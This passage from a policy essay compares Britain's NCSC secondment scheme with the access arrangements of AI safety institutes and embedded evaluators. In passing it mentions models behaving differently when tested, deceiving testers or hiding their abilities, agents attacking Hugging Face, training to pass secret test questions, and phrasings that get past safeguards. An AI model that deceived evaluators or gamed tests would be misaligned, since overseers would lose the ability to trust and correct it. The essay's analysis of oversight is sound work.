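There appears to be no public record of a company or secondee abusing i100. NCC Group's description of participants as "partners not just providers" suggests one possible reason. A partner has some stake in the result and may be more willing to point out a mistake than a supplier paid to do what the agency asks. Companies would try to influence the NCSC even if i100 didn't exist, and officials can at least supervise a secondee who sits beside them. A company that exploited its place would risk its reputation with the NCSC and the other companies in the scheme.

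The more likely an abuse is to become public, the more reassuring the lack of known cases is. Suppose someone thinks, before looking, that there is a 50% chance that a serious abuse has occurred. Finding none would lower that chance to about 17% if eight in ten such abuses became public, but only to about 47% if one in ten did.

The NCSC is probably closer to the second case. Journalists can't use the Freedom of Information Act to get secondees' declarations of interest from GCHQ. The secondees can't discuss secret work, and a rival that lost business because of a slanted requirement might never know why. The published figures on i100 cover numbers and hosts' ratings, but not conflicts. Hodge's committee could make its case because MPs questioned the accountancy firms in public and KPMG had printed brochures about its role.

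Parliament can already examine secret work through the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees GCHQ and whose members can see classified material. The Lords committee that criticised HMRC's secondees in 2013 cited it as an example of how to combine scrutiny with secrecy. The Intelligence and Security Committee could ask the NCSC how many secondees declared a conflict last year and how many had to leave a project as a result. Publishing those numbers would not endanger any source.

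## What AI institutes can take from these arrangements

An AI institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI systems. Like the NCSC, it has to understand systems owned by private companies, which employ most of the people who know how those systems work. But an AI developer that gives an institute access is submitting its own product for assessment, whereas a bank that reports an intrusion to the NCSC is the victim of a crime.

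### Access by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, an ordinary ministry. The government set it up in 2023 without legal power to demand access to a model, so it has tested what companies agreed to show it. The UK signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. These are statements of intent, and a company that stopped cooperating would probably not be breaching a contract.

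The memorandums cover much besides testing. OpenAI's covers sharing technical information with AISI, using AI in public services, and possible investment in British data centres. An official who complained about poor access would therefore be criticising a company that other officials hoped would invest. Google DeepMind's partnership with AISI includes access to its models and data, joint publications, and work on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. An institute can learn things from joint research that it would not learn from testing alone, but it also becomes a co-author with a company it may have to criticise.

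The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that it had worked with both governments' institutes and with independent testers. It said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

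Testing a nearly finished model can miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that developers use models internally long before release, and that much of the risk depends on how well a company monitors them. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that no such test could have caught the problem behind an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside developers, but its argument can be judged separately from that interest.

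### Hiring and company money

AISI has relied more on hiring than on secondments. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. The institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but low compared with pay at leading developers.

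Unlike an i100 secondee, someone who leaves an AI developer to join an institute no longer depends on their old employer for promotion, but they may still own its shares. If a recruit held £1 million of shares in a developer, and publishing a critical report lowered the company's value by 2%, the recruit would lose £20,000. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. An institute could adopt the same rule, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Recruits who couldn't sell theirs couldn't work on that developer's models, which are probably the ones they know best.

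Companies also pay for posts in government. Meta gave $1 million for a fellowship, run by the Alan Turing Institute, that places AI engineers in the UK government to build tools for public services. Paying for someone to test models would be more worrying, but a team that builds its tools on Meta's free models may come to prefer them. In the United States, the Horizon Institute for Public Service has used money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with past ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, to place fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Paying through a charity puts some distance between a donor and a fellow's work, but it can also make the connection harder to see.

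### Sharing threat information

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, is the nearest thing AI developers have to CiSP. In March 2025 it announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. For example, one developer might warn the others about a way of wording requests that gets past safeguards, or about a group using its models to write malicious software.

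The forum belongs to the companies, so a government institute may hear about these exchanges only if a member shares them. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a separate centre for sharing information about AI security threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such a centre could include power companies and hospitals that use AI, whose engineers may notice an attack before the developer does.

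Developers have good reason to share information about outside attackers, since a criminal who gets past one model's safeguards will often try the same method on another. They have much less reason to tell rivals that their own model deceived its testers. CiSP's members were also embarrassed about their weaknesses, but a bank could blame a breach on an outside attacker.

### Evaluators inside the developer

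In 2026 two developers began bringing in people from outside organisations to assess them. This reverses the direction of i100, because the visitor now works among the people being assessed. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators with access comparable to an employee's could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about their use, and talk to staff.

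Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company also supplied equipment and workspace. The work had begun in August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units developers use to measure how much their models are used.

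Anthropic also pays for evaluation by the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that has built a large business on one client's money has a reason to keep that client happy.

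OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It may redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. The terms differ in other ways:

| Evaluator and host | What the host provides | Main limits on publication | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No fee; free tokens, equipment and workspace | Anthropic may redact non-public information | Its conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
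| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Tools, computing power and access to selected models and records | OpenAI may redact confidential information and decline to confirm what staff said | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; computing power, devices and workspace | OpenAI may ask for redactions and bars results on internal-only models | A report on released models |
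| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from one large training run | OpenAI may redact confidential information | Its assessment of misbehaviour in that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Access to study how models work internally | OpenAI may redact confidential information | Selected findings; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire's role looks more like technical help than an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest that rules about fees would not address.

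### How much the evaluators can tell the public

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. METR's first report from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much a company can still withhold. It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that could speed up other developers.

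That reason is sensible and may well be the true one, but a reader still has to trust METR for much of the argument. The redactions resemble the NCSC's removal of sources from secret warnings, except that GCHQ removes its own secrets, whereas Anthropic was editing evidence about itself. METR could say that redactions had affected the report, so readers can at least give it less weight.

METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that Anthropic fully controlled probably could not have said this.

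OpenAI's terms are tighter. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised on 12 September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

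Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects OpenAI from gossip, and a remark that can't be published may still help Apollo decide where to look. But an engineer's remark that "nobody reads those alerts" is the kind of knowledge that makes i100 useful, and OpenAI could refuse to confirm it. Apollo may then disclose the refusal. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment.

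Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement that AI institutes could borrow. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, and can also take disputes there. The public will get a redacted report. A government institute could read the complete findings too, and check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion. The NCSC does something similar when it briefs a few cleared people in a company on intelligence it can't publish. Developers would have to trust the institute with their secrets, but letting a few officials read a report on a secure computer would pose less risk than publishing it.

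### Anonymity among six companies

Anonymous posts are easier to trace in a small group. CiSP has roughly 5,500 member organisations, so a clue that ruled out 90% of them would still leave about 550 that could have written a post. Only six companies signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, so a company reading another's anonymous post would have five possible sources to consider, even without any clues. If the post mentioned an unusual training method, that might narrow the five to one.

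METR ran into the same limit in a pilot assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR would redact or anonymise the companies' non-public information at their request. Readers still knew that an anonymised detail came from one of four named companies, and staff at those companies could probably narrow it down further.

An institute can sometimes conceal who reported a problem by reproducing it independently. Suppose a developer tells AISI that a certain phrasing makes its model explain how to attack a water plant. AISI could test the phrasing on other companies' models and give each company the result for its own model, without revealing who first reported it. This fails if the phrasing works only on the original model, but then the other developers have less need of the warning.

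One advantage of a small group over CiSP is that everybody can see who contributes. If five developers report safeguard failures every month and the sixth never does, the institute can ask why. Named sharing among a few companies may therefore suit developers better than an anonymous platform. Anonymity still makes sense for the thousands of organisations that use their models. A hospital whose AI assistant leaked patients' records could warn other hospitals without giving its name.

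Traffic Light Protocol labels would not solve the developers' main problem, because they only restrict whom a recipient may tell. A rival that learned how another developer had made training cheaper could use the method without telling anybody. CiSP kept its members to technical detail partly to avoid breaches of competition law, but technical detail is often the most commercially valuable thing AI developers have. An institute would need rules on how recipients may use information, and would sometimes have to keep it from other developers.

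### Without GCHQ's legal position

Section 19, which allows people to give GCHQ confidential information, does not cover AISI because AISI is not an intelligence service. A developer could therefore use section 19 to tell the NCSC, but not AISI, about flaws that its contract with a cloud supplier forbids it to reveal. The same applies to an engineer bound by a confidentiality agreement, although whistleblowing law might offer some protection.

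The NCSC could act as a go-between, and GCHQ's functions would probably allow this if spies were trying to steal a developer's model. The NCSC is less suited to passing on evidence that a model misleads its users or hides its abilities from testers. An institute that depended on such evidence would do better with its own statutory information gateway.

AISI's department is also subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so a developer that deals directly with AISI has to rely on the exemptions available to any company. The best is probably the one for information that an authority obtained in confidence and could be sued for releasing. That exemption may not cover AISI's own test results, since AISI produced them rather than obtaining them. This would leave the weaker exemption for commercial interests.

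Parliament could give AISI the same exemption as GCHQ, or move the institute into GCHQ. Either change would reassure developers, but the public would lose the right to ask what the institute had found. The NCSC can show its value by blocking malicious websites even if nobody knows how it found them. Much of an AI institute's value lies in telling people outside the company that built a model whether it is dangerous, which is difficult if they can't see the evidence. A narrower exemption for model designs, security weaknesses and dangerous instructions would protect what developers most need to keep secret.

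AI institutes could more easily copy the NCSC's promise not to tell the data protection regulator about a victim without the victim's consent. AISI could promise not to pass an engineer's informal account of a failed safeguard to a regulator unless the company agreed. But the promise would have to exclude cases of immediate danger. If a developer told AISI that its agents were attacking a hospital, officials could not wait for the developer's consent before warning the hospital.

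### When the secondee's employer is under examination

An i100 secondee from a power company mostly helps the NCSC against attackers who threaten power companies too. The employer may want cheaper advice or a sale, but it also wants the attacks to fail. An AI institute, however, may work alongside an engineer from a company whose model it is testing, and that company has a great deal to gain from a good result.

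The two kinds of work overlap when developers face the same attackers. An engineer from one developer could help AISI advise all of them on stopping spies from stealing models. An arrangement like i100 would suit this work well, but it would be a very poor way to judge whether a model is safe to release.

An institute could also borrow staff from evaluators instead of developers. METR already partners with AISI, and METR's staff have seen how several developers work without being employed by them. They could not tell AISI everything they had learned, because they owe the developers confidentiality, but they could teach its staff how to run a good assessment. They may also have ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre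 with some of them.

### Borrowing one engineer

Suppose AISI borrows an engineer from a developer, here called Alder, for six months. The engineer knows how to train AI agents and how agents learn to cheat on tests. AISI also tests models from Alder's rival, Birch. The institute might divide the work like this:

| Work | The engineer's role | What the institute loses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing Alder's models | None, except answering written questions that the institute keeps on file | Quick help from the person most likely to spot a wrong setting |
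| Testing Birch's models | None | A skilled tester, and a comparison with Alder's methods |
| Building software that runs tests | Full part, but without seeing the secret test questions | Advice on whether the questions are realistic |
| Testing models that anybody can download | Full part, with a second person repeating the tests | Staff time spent on repetition |
| Protecting models from theft | Full part, but details of Birch's incidents only if Birch agrees | Some connections between attacks on the two companies |
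| Setting the score at which a model counts as dangerous | Explains what is technically possible, then leaves the discussion | A challenge to officials who have misunderstood the explanation |

The secret test questions need special care. If Alder learned them, it could train a model to answer them safely without making the model any safer elsewhere. Even if the engineer never handed over a copy, knowing that AISI tests for a certain trick could influence what Alder trains for next, perhaps unintentionally.

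Downloadable models can create a conflict of interest, even though they look safe to share because anybody can inspect them. Alder sells access to a model that it keeps private, so it might gain customers if AISI found that free models were dangerous. Even an honest engineer may look harder for faults in a competitor's product, so somebody else should repeat the tests.

Data is harder to divide than tasks. The engineer should not see Birch's model, its test results or its correspondence with AISI. Even the date of a test is sensitive, because it suggests when Birch plans to release something. METR (2026) deals with this by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. AISI could do the same, but the engineer would then have to miss many team meetings, and colleagues would have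 to be careful about what they discussed at lunch. i100 is valuable partly because people overhear things and ask questions nobody had planned, and AISI would lose much of that benefit.

The engineer should also not see Alder's results before Alder does. The institute can send both companies a draft and invite factual corrections in writing. This takes longer than asking in person, but it gives the institute a record of what each company wanted to change.

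The engineer could be a named author of a paper on test software, with Alder's name beside theirs. But the engineer should not write or edit a report that assesses Alder, Birch or the market in which they compete, even though this means some reports will contain errors that the engineer would have caught. Alder should also agree not to mention the placement in its advertising. Otherwise, it could market the engineer's experience as KPMG marketed its staff's work on the patent box.

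Whether the placement is part-time or full-time also matters. On i100's pattern of a day a week, the engineer would return to Alder every Tuesday with fresh knowledge of AISI's tests. A full-time placement allows a cooling-off period at the end, which OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also provide for. For example, the engineer might stay away from Alder's work on passing government tests for three months after leaving AISI. But Alder would lose a valuable employee for longer and might refuse to lend one.

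AISI should pay for the placement. The NCSC doesn't pay i100 secondees so that they stay independent of the agency, but that independence matters less when the agency is judging their employer. If the engineer costs Alder £600,000 a year, six months would cost AISI £300,000. That is expensive for one person, but the government gave AISI's predecessor £100 million in initial funding in 2023. Paying would stop Alder from treating the placement as a favour, though the engineer would still have an interest in returning to a good job there.

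Under these restrictions, the engineer can still build tools, study downloadable models and help with security. The institute loses the engineer's help in judging Alder, which drew on knowledge nobody else could easily supply. It can recover some of that knowledge by openly questioning Alder's staff as part of examining the company, rather than treating one of them as a colleague.

### Capture in AI policy

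Research on capture in AI policy is young and relies heavily on expert opinion. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence government. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, nine mentioned control of information, and seven mentioned cultural capture by people whom officials admire.

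These numbers show what worried the experts, not how often capture had happened. The interviews also took place before developers hosted embedded evaluators. Still, two of the channels apply closely to an AI institute. A developer that decides which models and records the institute can see controls the institute's information, and may also set its agenda, because people tend to study what they have data on.

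The best later evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which presents the pilot with the four developers. In a footnote, the evaluator explained that it needed good working relationships with companies and that this had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

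Each of these choices is defensible, and METR stood by its conclusions. A careful researcher should leave out claims that the evidence doesn't support. But METR had more reason to hesitate over borderline claims because it needed the companies to invite it back. This incentive doesn't depend on payment or threats. An institute that relies on voluntary agreements has the same incentive, and its ministers may also want the companies' investment.

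METR had also let any company leave the pilot silently before the company approved the use of its information. If ten companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst results left, the public would read a truthful report on eight companies and never learn that two were missing. All four participants named in METR's report stayed, but readers had to trust that nobody else had left.

Gyges goes much further and argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can withdraw its access. He argues that an accountant with similar personal ties to a client would have to step aside. The point about access matters most for governments, because an institute can hire more people and write stricter rules on friendships, but neither helps if the company can withdraw access. METR's published disagreement with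 Anthropic shows that an evaluator can be useful even when it depends on the company, but not what would happen if METR found something that threatened the release of a major product.

### Whether access should be compulsory

The European Union has already made cooperation compulsory. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, with access to source code if necessary. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, so they have little track record yet. METR gives technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office, which suggests that legal powers don't remove the need for outside expertise.

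Compulsory access would end silent exits and let an institute choose what to examine. It would also make embedded evaluators more like the supervisors who work inside banks, a comparison drawn by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic could end METR's visit, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor for asking difficult questions.

Richard Horne's worry that legal powers would bring lawyers into frank conversations also applies to AI institutes. But AI developers have already negotiated written terms covering which employees an evaluator may meet and what it may publish, so an institute has less frankness to lose than the NCSC does when a victim first calls. Engineers might still write fewer candid messages if they expected officials to read them.

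The lack of agreed standards is a more serious difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control, and companies seldom make safety claims that outsiders could test. A compulsory audit might therefore produce a nearly meaningless certificate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute, and that evaluators report the results publicly. This would help, though developers could choose claims they knew they could meet.

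Cotra's argument is much stronger against compulsory pass marks than against compulsory access. Officials don't need to know what score makes a model safe before they ask to see the results. They might also learn how to set a sensible score from the evidence. A law could start by requiring developers to give the institute access to their records, and leave decisions about release until the tests improve.

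A government could afford the staff to examine AI developers fully and regularly, but it might struggle to recruit them without hiring heavily from the companies they would examine. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks). Repeating it at five developers twice a year would take about 275 person-weeks, or roughly six people working 46 weeks each. That covers only one subject, and a full examination of training, security and safeguards might need ten times as many people, or about 60 specialists.

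The UK has a further problem because most leading developers are American. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then delay the release or skip Britain altogether. The EU's larger market gives it more bargaining power. A British law requiring the same records as the EU's would add little work for developers and give them less reason to leave.

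Some legal requirements would burden developers very little. A law could let developers negotiate the scope of an assessment but require them to give the institute the full report, tell the public if they ended the assessment early, and let the evaluator say what they had refused to show. METR, Apollo and Transluce have already negotiated some of these rights, but each new evaluator currently has to negotiate them again, and the company can refuse.
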